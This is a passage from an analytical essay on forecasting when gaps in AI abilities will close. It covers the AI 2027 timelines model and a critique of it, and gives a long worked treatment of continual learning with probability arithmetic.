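If scaffolding can't close a gap, somebody has to change the model or the way it learns. That might take a few months of tuning, or an idea nobody has had yet. A forecaster therefore has to judge how large the missing advance is and how long advances of that size usually take.

### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott sort research into three sizes. The two modest sizes are incremental "business-as-usual" work and a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models. The largest is a paradigm shift.

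An October 2025 analysis assessed how large an advance was needed for each ability on which GPT-5 lost points under the ten-part definition of AGI.

| Gap | Main evidence | Size of advance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a test called SPACE, scores rose from 43.8% (GPT-4o) to 70.8% (GPT-5); people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Memory for places | On a test called MindCube, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7% between the same two models | Business as usual |
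| Hearing and speech | A start-up, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest companies | Business as usual |
| Hallucination | Anthropic's models hallucinated far less than GPT-5 | Business as usual |
| Judging what is physically possible | General progress tends to improve many abilities at once | Business as usual |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, but companies had ideas close to existing methods | Standard breakthrough |

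The case is strongest for visual reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out 15 months apart, and a logistic curve through their scores reaches the human average about 16 months after GPT-5, around the end of 2026. The case is weakest for judging physical events. Scores there were near chance, so there was no trend to extend, and LeCun thinks a more fundamental advance may be necessary. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised by a large improvement in this area, but that is a weaker claim than expecting one.

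How much research it would take to fix hallucination depends on how rare it has to become. One company had already done much better than another, so better methods clearly existed, but a lawyer who needs every citation to be real may have to wait for a larger research advance.

### Placing a deficit

The best sign that a fix will take only modest research is a remedy that already works on a small scale. Researchers had one for the reversal curse within two months of naming it. Nobody had such a remedy for the limits of perceptrons, and finding one took more than a decade.

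A fix that works on a small model is much more promising if it improves with compute. Suppose a new training method raises a small model's score from 0% to 45%. If a model ten times as large reaches 60% with the same method, a company can expect further gains from using more compute. If the larger model also gets 45%, the method has probably fixed only part of the problem. A forecaster needs results from at least two model sizes to tell these cases apart.

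A neglected gap can close quickly once somebody works on it. Voice models may be an example, since Khoja and Hiscott suspect that they lag because the largest companies have other priorities. But if many well-funded groups have tried for years to close a gap, it is probably large. Adversarial examples have been a famous problem for about a decade, so it would be odd to call the fix routine research.

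There is less evidence on how long each size of fix takes. In one case, Patel counts about two years from GPT-4 to o1. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks has two advances since the transformer: the training on human feedback that produced chatbots, in 2022, and reasoning models, in 2024. Two advances in nine years is a rate of about 0.22 a year, which gives a 59% chance of at least one more within four years. The next advance may not fix the particular deficit, so a forecaster might put the chance of one that does at 40%. The age rule gives a 31% chance of a paradigm shift within four years. The chance of a shift that also supplies the missing ability is perhaps half that.

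Usually the forecaster is unsure which size the deficit needs. Suppose the chances are 30% for business as usual, 50% for a standard breakthrough and 20% for a paradigm shift, and that business-as-usual gaps have an 80% chance of closing within four years. Then the chance for this deficit is

0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 47%.

An error of ten points in the estimate for paradigm shifts would change the result by only two points. Moving 20 points of probability from a standard breakthrough to business as usual would add eight points to the result. In this example, looking for small-scale remedies is therefore more useful than trying to predict when the next paradigm shift will arrive.

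### A model with seven gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario, is the fullest attempt to estimate how long specific gaps in AI's abilities would take to close. It estimates when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human research engineer. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own estimates.

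The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people were given up to eight hours to do. It then lists what such a system would still lack. Each milestone includes everything in the one before and adds a requirement, such as doing the same work without ready-made tests, so AI has to pass them in order.

For each gap, the forecasters gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing its true length, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table shows their medians, with the ranges in brackets.

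| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
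| The specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic treated the lengths as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, except for the gap for month-long tasks, which comes from a separate simulation. The median of each lognormal length is the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. For Lifland's estimate of the missing feedback, it is √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months. But the mean is about 21 months, because the gap could be several years longer than the median and only a few months shorter. The bottom row therefore underestimates the total. The model instead draws a random length for each gap, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times.

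The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because if one of these gaps is hard to close, the others probably are too. The chance that three particular gaps all take longer than their medians is 31% with this correlation, compared with 12.5% if the draws were independent. A forecaster who treats the gaps as independent will give a date that looks much more precise than it is.

The last steps convert the months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. In the model, research speeds up as AI passes the milestones, but growth in compute and in the number of researchers slows from about 2029. The median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027 with Jurkovic's numbers, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. All three then pushed their overall forecasts back by one or two years to allow for factors outside the model.

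### The gap for missing feedback

FutureSearch's medians total 32 months more than Lifland's, and 12 of those months come from the estimate for working without feedback. That estimate also matters outside programming, where much work has no ready-made tests.

Lifland built his estimate from guesses. He thought that taking away the chance to make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one would set AI back 1 to 18 months. That would be 5–50% of the way to tasks whose results are very hard to judge, so the multiplier should be 2 to 20. (He wrote 10 for the upper end, but only 20 fits the percentages and his result.) He also assumed that earlier milestones would already have covered 50–90% of the distance, leaving 10–50%. Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives 4.24 × 6.32 × 0.224 = 6 months.

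Jurkovic also looked at data from METR, which had divided its tasks into tidy and messy ones. He checked how long after models reached a given success rate on the tidy tasks they reached it on the messy ones. The lag was 15 months for tasks of under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. A separate calculation from RE-Bench gave 6 to 12 months. Although his evidence supports a longer gap, he settled on a median of 3 months, partly because he thought that training on tasks with checkable answers might carry over to other tasks.

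Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch doubts that it will carry over so easily. He argues that if a software task takes people six months, researchers can hardly build an AI for it in much less time, because they may need that long to produce examples or check the results. This is too strong as a general rule, since developers can check many long tasks at once and models may learn from shorter ones. But later evidence supports the direction of his argument, since in November 2026 models still did worse than people on work without checkable answers.

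FutureSearch also allowed almost 15 months for anything not on the list, while Lifland allowed 5.5 months and Jurkovic 3. Schwarz expected most of the trouble to come from communication among agents, such as deciding who does which part of a project and how to combine the results. A step-by-step estimate needs an allowance like this because any step the estimator hasn't thought of would otherwise count as zero months.

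### A bug and a critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these forecasts. It led to the discovery of a bug in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. Suppose AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole factor, which gives 3.06:

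- intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 = 1.87
- in the code: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

Fixing this moved the median about nine months later.

titotal had broader objections too. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that they had chosen by judgement. AI Futures' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published by the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes that they joined the parts of the model badly.

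The main dispute was about METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do, which drives the largest gap in the table. Lifland gave 45% to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. In the group's simpler model, which only extends METR's trend, the first doubling takes about 4.5 months, so all later doublings, however many there are, fit into

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

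The horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, and titotal pointed out that the date would be the same if today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

AI Futures replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assume a longer first doubling. They added that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so growth has to speed up at some point. This is a fair argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show when it would start or how strong it would be. Lifland later tested his intuitions by comparing the difficulty of different jumps. One comparison implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and another implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

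Together, the corrections moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. AI Futures answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, a student who ignores AI when choosing law school is in effect assuming it won't change the profession soon. AI Futures is right about this, but it justifies using a rough model only if the user knows how much the forecast moves when a doubtful assumption changes.

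The group's next model, released in December (AI Futures, 2025), replaced the list of gaps with a guess about how long a time horizon AI needs to automate coding. With median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the accelerating version of the simpler model. About two years of the five-year delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and updated settings added about a year each. Most of the change came from better modelling, with little from new evidence about AI. In November 2026, METR's new estimate of Anthropic's pace prompted Lifland to move his dates again, this time earlier.

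### When the fix is a new paradigm

None of this helps much if the missing advance is an idea that nobody can describe. Alexander still expects little delay in that case. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that companies have no reason to risk money on anything else while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they "already have lying around", and progress would resume with whichever one worked. He discounts the five-year gap between the transformer and ChatGPT because companies spent most of it scaling up, and they already have the data centres for the next idea.

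Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thinks a new paradigm could spread very fast, but he doesn't believe anyone has it yet. He expects language models never to reach superintelligence, even with better training and scaffolding. He cites the human cortex as evidence that a better method exists, since it learned to do science and build rockets without anyone redesigning it for those tasks. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex learns, but none has produced a system of comparable ability. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may be no more than 30 person-years of research away once somebody finds the method and it does something impressive, but when that will happen is unknown.

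The two men disagree about whether a workable proposal already exists. Money alone doesn't guarantee one. Byrnes gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Companies have spent far more than that on AI, but he says even billions of dollars would not necessarily have produced a proof. Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection. He expects a weak version of any new method to appear first. Companies could combine it with language models, so existing systems would improve gradually and there would be some warning.

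AI could also find the missing idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in AI Futures, expects paradigm shifts to start soon after AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Byrnes compared language models to earlier research aids such as Google and the programming library PyTorch, which helped researchers without replacing them. That comparison was more convincing in 2025 than it is now that AI can solve famous open problems in mathematics. But the search for a new paradigm lacks the precise statement and the way to check answers that a mathematical problem has.

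A forecaster can give weight to both accounts. Suppose that companies start looking for a new paradigm today, and that their chance of finding one that works within five years is 90% if Alexander is right and 20% if Byrnes is right. A forecaster who puts 40% on Alexander and 60% on Byrnes gets a combined chance of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. If five years then passed without success, the probability that Alexander was right would drop from 40% to about 8%, and the forecaster should expect a much longer wait. But the five years only begin when companies look seriously, and Alexander's own argument implies that they may put this off for as long as scaling keeps working.

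### Whether AI speeds up the research

Estimates based on how long past research took will be too long if AI now does part of the work. Lifland and Jurkovic report Jurkovic's 2025 guess that chatbots and coding assistants had made the discovery of better algorithms 3–30% faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was much higher, at about twice the historical rate of progress, but the low end of its range was 1.3 times that rate.

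Success on research tasks is easier to measure than research speed, but it can be a misleading guide to speed. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours within seven months, but OpenAI's research didn't necessarily go twice as fast, because people still have to find and repair the failures. Some parts of research also can't go any faster. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly allowed for limited compute when they guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%.

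A lasting speed-up also has diminishing returns, which the group's original model left out. Suppose each doubling of total research to date brings the same amount of progress, and the total has been growing by 20% a year. If AI doubles the effort from now on, progress is twice as fast at first. Eventually the total is twice what it would have been, which is worth one extra doubling, or 3.8 years at the old pace. AI can't shorten the wait by more than that, however long the wait was, unless it later more than doubles the effort.

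| Wait at the old pace | Effort 1.3 times as large | Effort twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 8.8 years | 7.0 years |

AI's contribution may well keep growing, as it does in both of the group's models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wanted to extrapolate from measurements, taken every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding, but he did not have the data. Until those data exist, a forecaster can calculate the curve with factors of 1.3 and 2 to see how much the difference matters.

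The factor should probably be larger for business-as-usual research than for a breakthrough, because an agent can try a thousand small changes to a training method overnight and keep those that raise a score. Choosing a research direction takes what AI Futures call "research taste", which they model separately from coding.

The deficit may also limit how much AI can help to fix it. If AI can't do good research without learning from its own experiments over several months, a forecaster shouldn't count on a large speed-up before that deficit is fixed. Kokotajlo thinks AI could get round the lack of continual learning with enormous collections of notes, frequent updates to the weights and lessons from all the agents in use. If so, AI could speed up the search for a proper fix while it still has the deficit.

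## Merging the estimates: continual learning worked through

By now a forecaster has several probabilities for the same deficit: one from the record of earlier deficits, perhaps one from a trend, and one for each route to a fix. The main danger in merging them is counting the same evidence twice.

Suppose scaling has a 20% chance of closing a deficit by some date, scaffolding 30% and modest research 40%. If the routes are independent, they all fail with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. But the same obstacle may block all three. For example, if nobody can tell good work from bad in a task, it is hard to train a model, check its attempts or test a new method. In the extreme case, scaling and scaffolding succeed only when the obstacle is mild enough for modest research to succeed too, so the chance of closing the deficit is 40%, the same as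 for modest research alone. Most deficits fall between these two cases, and a forecaster who can't say where can use the midpoint, 53%.

The base rate already covers every route, since each old deficit closed by whichever route worked first. If the base rate is 38%, the forecaster should average it with the 53%, because both are estimates of the same probability. It would be a mistake to treat the base rate as a fourth route, which would raise the 53% to 71%, or to multiply the two numbers, which would give 20%.

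### Averaging odds, and when to widen

It is usually better to average log-odds than percentages. If the estimates have log-odds *L*₁ and *L*₂, and the forecaster gives the first a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the merged log-odds are

L = *w* *L*₁ + (1 − *w*) *L*₂.

Averaging the log-odds of 38% and 53% with equal weights gives 45%, about the same as an ordinary average. The choice of method matters when an estimate is close to 0% or 100%. For 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but averaging log-odds gives 9%. The 1% estimate has a strong effect on that result, so a forecaster should give it a low weight if the method behind it doesn't justify such confidence. If new evidence doubles the odds in both estimates, it also doubles the odds of the log-odds average, so the forecaster can update before or after averaging and get the same result.

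An ordinary weighted average is right when the two estimates come from rival theories and only one theory is true, as with Alexander's and Byrnes's views of new paradigms. Suppose the theories are equally likely, and the deficit has a 1% chance of closing under one and a 50% chance under the other. The overall chance is then about 25%.

The merged number is often still too confident, especially when all the estimates rest on the same few cases and essays. A forecaster can move it toward 50% by multiplying the log-odds by, for example, 0.8. An 80% chance then becomes 75%, and a 10% chance becomes 15%. Applied to a whole curve, this leaves the median date unchanged and spreads the other dates further from it.

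Occasionally the average is too close to 50%. If two people start at 50% and each learns a different fact that triples the odds, they will both say 75%, but someone who knew both facts would say 90%. Estimates about AI are rarely based on such separate evidence.

### Two readings of continual learning

AI lacks continual learning in a weak sense, because it doesn't keep facts and preferences from one session to the next, and in a strong sense, because it doesn't get better at a job over several months as a person does.

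| Reading | Test | The deficit has closed when |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Over three months of ordinary sessions, a tester tells an assistant 100 facts, preferences and corrections, some of which replace earlier ones, and then sets tasks that depend on them | the assistant applies at least 95 of them without a reminder, for at most $100 a month |
| Strong | Ten employers each give the same office job to an AI and to a new human employee for six months | in at least nine jobs, reviewers who don't know which is which find that the AI improved as much as the person and works as well at the end, at no more than the person's salary |

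Both tests allow any scaffolding. A named organisation would choose the facts and the jobs on the day of the test, and the result is due by the end of 2028 or 2031.

The strong test follows an example from Patel (2025), who wants to hire an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He asked for this in any white-collar work, so requiring a pass in only nine jobs out of ten is slightly lenient. A system with an independent 90% chance of passing in each job would have a 74% chance of passing in at least nine and a 35% chance of passing in all ten. The test takes six months, so a system must start work by the middle of 2028 to pass by the end of that year.

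Neither test depends on whether the model's weights change, because an employer who wants a better video editor won't care where the lesson is stored. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves the term continual learning for systems whose weights do change. ChatGPT recalling a user's name would not count, because it only looks the name up. The distinction matters for safety because a company can delete a bad note but doesn't know how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights.

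### Catastrophic forgetting

If a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release, but new training tends to destroy old knowledge.

A tiny model might predict café bills by adding one weight for a coffee and another for a cake. Training on bills for one of each, which come to $8, sets both weights to 4. If the model then trains only on bills for a single coffee, which costs $5, the coffee weight rises to 5 and the cake weight stays at 4, since no cake appears on these bills. The model now predicts the new bills correctly but predicts $9 for a coffee and a cake. Weights of 5 and 3 would fit both kinds of bill, and the model would learn them if some old bills were mixed in with the new ones.

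The same thing happens in a large network, where every weight contributes to many skills. Researchers first saw it in toy models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. People forget too, but gradually. A common explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

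Companies have partial remedies. They can mix old data into the new, as with the café bills, which works but costs more. Or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which is enough to change a recipe but not to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

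Decades of research on forgetting may be weak evidence about how hard it is for an AI to learn a job. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly tested whether a model can learn new categories without losing the old ones, and that their methods often fail on other problems, such as controlling a robot. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also concludes that the field focused on the wrong problems. If so, there have been few failed attempts since 1989 to build an AI that learns like an employee. This is a reason to date the strong deficit from Patel's 2025 essay, as the base rate below does.

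### New ways to change the weights

Google's researchers have published the best-known recent designs. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a large model. When the text contains something surprising, the small network updates its weights at once, while the large model's weights stay fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, arranges the whole model in layers that learn at different speeds, so that the fast layers pick up new information while the slow ones retain what the model learned earlier.

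Ali Behrouz and his colleagues used Nested Learning to build a model called HOPE, which beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly showed that HOPE forgot less, and did not test whether it could learn a new skill in a real setting. HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number outsiders estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less", and that people still have to feed it neatly packaged data. Behrouz also doubted that his results were enough.

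A much older approach is test-time training, also known as dynamic evaluation. The model predicts the next word, sees the actual word, and takes a small training step before continuing. Gwern, in *dynamic evaluation*, traces it to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2010, which improved the prediction of English text. Because the method needs no change to the architecture, it is slightly discouraging that sixteen years later it has not produced anything like an experienced colleague. One reason may be that predicting a transcript is a poor way to learn a job. As Patel points out, people don't get better at their jobs by memorising every word of the working day.

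On-policy self-distillation is meant to keep only the useful part. Say a model spends a week helping an architect and learns from her corrections that she never puts a bathroom next to the kitchen. One copy of the model, the teacher, keeps the whole week in its context. Another copy, the student, starts without it. The student drafts a new floor plan, and at every word the training compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next words. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Eventually the student should draw the plan as the teacher would, without needing the week in its context.

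This is a promising design for on-the-job learning. It doesn't need a computer to grade the floor plan, and it gives feedback on every word, where ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward at the end. But after the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher's feedback on the words that follow is of little use, although researchers have proposed having the teacher rewrite the rest. The student also can only learn what the teacher picked up during the session, so if a week of context isn't enough for the teacher to understand the architect's taste, the student can't learn it through distillation.

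In February 2026 the company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA adapter for it, with no separate training run. A commenter on Byrnes's post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* was particularly impressed by it. Byrnes replied that such ideas are cool but are not what he means by real continual learning.

Patel also describes a more speculative idea that he calls dreaming, in which the AI builds a simulation of its work and practises in it. A program called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of real play it would probably beat a human novice, because it had played dozens of imagined moves for each real one. Nobody knows how to simulate an office nearly as well as an Atari game.

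Some products already update their models' weights using data from their users, but only with enormous amounts of it. The programming tool Cursor trains its edit-suggestion model on which suggestions people accept, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. It learns the same task from every user. In June 2026 Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users. One person produces far too little data for ordinary training to do this.

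Price could be another obstacle. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, cites a rough calculation that a company uses its chips efficiently only when one set of weights serves more than 2,400 requests at once. A single customer with a full set of personal weights might therefore pay over a hundred times as much as one who shares weights. Small adapters would avoid most of this extra cost, and a large firm could fill the capacity by itself. Start-ups are trying to make the approach work. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram's plan, which has not yet produced a result, to put a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model has the same knowledge of the company as an employee of several years.

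### Notes and long contexts

Products mostly rely on notes. Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database, and programming agents summarise a long session before continuing. These summaries can omit important details. Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as a careful programmer would do anyway.

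*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to keep better notes. The training would reward a model when its notes help with later tasks, and would penalise long notes. Some of the later tasks would be dissimilar, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. The author has not tried this. The method would not need a new kind of model, and it might well be enough for the weak reading.

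A simpler idea is to keep everything in the context, but this takes a lot of memory. Patel says that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token. If an office worker deals with 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work would come to about 6 million tokens and take up about two terabytes, roughly 14 times the size of the model itself. Newer designs compress this a great deal, but a video editor would need far more memory than an office worker, since an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

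Long contexts can also make models less accurate. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use longer ones. Patel takes the remark as a hint that skill at short tasks does not carry over well to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark could equally mean that companies should train on longer contexts.

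The best direct evidence comes from Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve with experience. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who works on it, complains that the field measures how smart agents are and ignores how much they learn. Snorkel AI reports that leaving earlier work in the context still beats more elaborate memory systems. It also reports that programming agents explore the same code from scratch in every session, whereas a person would no longer need to after one or two tasks. "That capability just doesn't exist in coding agents today," Asawa says. Snorkel sells services to AI developers, so it has some interest in reporting gaps like this, but the complaint matches Patel's.

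### Lambert's reply to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is asking for the wrong thing. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he says that language model systems will certainly learn continually, though not as humans do. Aircraft engineers got from the Wright brothers to the Boeing 737 without making their machines more like birds. He expects companies to improve the system around the model, with more context, more computing power and better tools, until the result looks just like human learning. The discussion on Interconnects adds that the weights need not change, because models can learn within their context.

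One reader there objected that you can talk to a model about a deep topic every day for a month, and it will recall some of the conversations but perform no better. The strong reading requires that better performance, while the weak one requires only recall. Lambert is probably right about the weak reading, since keeping a preference is largely a matter of storing and retrieving it. His case for the strong reading depends on improvements that hadn't arrived by late 2026. His argument does show that nobody should rule out scaling and scaffolding merely because they don't resemble what brains do.

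Patel's argument has changed since 2025, when he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models. By June 2026 he could list several ways, and no longer thought that architecture was fundamentally the bottleneck. He instead stressed the obstacle of sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Models learn quickly from what is in their context but very slowly through their weights, and a single job supplies little data. He sketched how an AI might learn at the end of 2027: it works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up or down, and distils a good week into its weights.

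Ryan Greenblatt had already argued, in a comment on the 2025 essay, that the gap between AI and people here is a matter of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust. AI does this less well because it misjudges its own work more easily and learns less from each attempt, though he thinks it is improving at both. Amodei's remark that continual learning is less hard than it seems is consistent with this view, but he gave no details of his company's evidence and has an obvious interest in the claim.

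Zvi thinks an advance about as large as the one behind reasoning models could be enough, and in 2025 he leaned toward betting that continual learning would arrive before Patel's date of 2032. He also disputes the lesson Patel drew from the two years between GPT-4 and o1. He says most of that time was spent having the idea and committing to it, and only about four months passed between knowing it worked and having the full system. If so, the wait for continual learning depends mainly on whether one of the ideas above is already the right one. The programmer Vitalik Buterin made the related point that limits of this kind tend to hold until someone finds a "magic trick".

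### Byrnes's linear algebra test

Byrnes has the most fundamental objection. Language models learn mainly by imitating text that people wrote. But when a person learns a subject over several months, her brain keeps changing, and the text she writes shows only the results. A model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes while it reads, and Byrnes thinks imitation can't teach it to do that.

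To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines training a model on text stripped of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model will fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. The ideas in linear algebra build on each other. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. The model has to work up through all of these ideas in one pass through its layers. A human student would need weeks to do this, but would then find the books easy to read.

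A commenter objected that the model can write out its reasoning. It could explain matrices to itself in plain words and build on that explanation in the next step, much as written steps let a transformer solve long sequential problems. Byrnes answered that the model reads its notes anew each time, so they are like one more chapter of a textbook it doesn't understand. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its early layers.

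The theorems about written steps support the commenter's view in principle, but they don't show that training would produce a model that learns this way efficiently. Nobody seems to have run the experiment, and running it is one of the more useful things a company could do for forecasters.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't rule out other routes. It concerns imitation with fixed weights, and he says in the same discussion that a program that collects new data and keeps training the model would be a different matter. He also believes that no change to the later stages of training could produce real continual learning, but, as a reader noted on Astral Codex Ten, he didn't argue for this in the post. Few office jobs require a new branch of mathematics. A new video editor has to learn one client's taste, using ideas that any model already has. The argument is more worrying for jobs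 with many strange, connected details, such as maintaining a company's twenty-year-old software.

### Sholto Douglas's forecast for 2026

On the podcast No Priors, Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*. The prediction has almost certainly failed on the strong reading. In August 2026 Patel was still writing about what will change once continual learning works, and he had not changed his mind by late November. No public system comes close to passing a six-month test in ten jobs. Douglas has a better case on the weak reading, since products now keep many facts and preferences between sessions, but nobody has shown that they do so as reliably as the test requires. A company may have something better that it hasn't released.

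One missed forecast should lower a forecaster's trust in the optimists, but not by very much. Suppose that at the start of 2026 you put 30% on a view like his, with a 50% chance of closing each year, and 70% on a slower view with a 10% chance. A year without closing had a 50% chance on the fast view and 90% on the slow one. Your 30% should therefore fall to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19%.

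### The weak reading in numbers

All the inputs from here on are illustrative judgements. Readers who disagree with one can replace it and repeat the arithmetic.

The forecaster takes the base rate from the record. At the end of 2026 the deficit is 1.5 years old, counted from Patel's essay. The weak test resembles the exam-like tests in the record, so the forecaster adds 5 years to the deficit's age, making it 6.5. Because AI now does some of the research, the forecaster cautiously counts each calendar year as 1.2 years of progress, so the two years to the end of 2028 count as 2.4. The odds of closing by then are 2.4/6.5, or 0.37. The cause, a lack of lasting storage, seems easy to work around. Models do well when someone pastes in the right notes, and a program can check whether they used them. The forecaster therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives a base rate of 36% for 2028 and,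 by the same method, 58% for 2031.

Existing products are much better evidence about this deficit than old cases are, so the routes get three quarters of the weight. The table shows three views of the routes together, and the merged result after widening by 0.8.

| Weak reading, end of 2028 / end of 2031 | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes together | 55% / 70% | 80% / 90% | 95% / 98% |
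| Merged result | 50% / 64% | 67% / 80% | 84% / 92% |

The sceptic might argue that 95 correct uses out of 100 is a high standard, particularly when new preferences replace old ones. Lowering it to 80 would raise all the estimates.

### The strong reading in numbers

For the strong reading, we have no trend to extend, because nobody has measured how much successive generations of models improve at a job over several months. Extending the trend therefore gets no weight, and the base rate and the routes get half each.

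The sceptic thinks that learning a job is like driving, where rare failures matter, and adds 20 years to the deficit's age. The optimist adds 5 years, and the middle case is 10. They also disagree about how much AI speeds up research. To account for the deficit's cause, the sceptic follows Byrnes and multiplies the odds by two thirds. The optimist multiplies the odds by one and a half, because he thinks self-distillation and similar methods show that a remedy exists. In the middle case, the odds stay the same.

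The answer to the first of the four scaffolding questions is fairly encouraging, since Patel found that a model starts to make good suggestions for an essay once he has rewritten a few paragraphs in the same session. The answers to the other three are worse. It may take weeks to find out whether an audience liked a video, summaries lose information as a job goes on, and notes that suit programming may not suit other work. The middle case therefore gives scaffolding only a 5% chance by 2028 and 10% by 2031.

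For modest research, the middle case uses the rate of two large advances in nine years. A system has to start the six-month test before each deadline, which leaves 1.5 years for 2028 and 4.5 for 2031. The chance of at least one such advance is 28% by the first deadline and 63% by the second. If about two thirds of these advances would fix this deficit, the chances fall to 19% and 42%, or roughly 20% and 40%. For a paradigm shift, the age rule and a 50% chance that the shift helps give 7% and 16%. The middle case lowers these to 5% and 15% because a new paradigm also needs time to develop.

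| Strong reading, end of 2028 / end of 2031 | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years added to the deficit's age | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Years of progress per calendar year | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Factor for the cause | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
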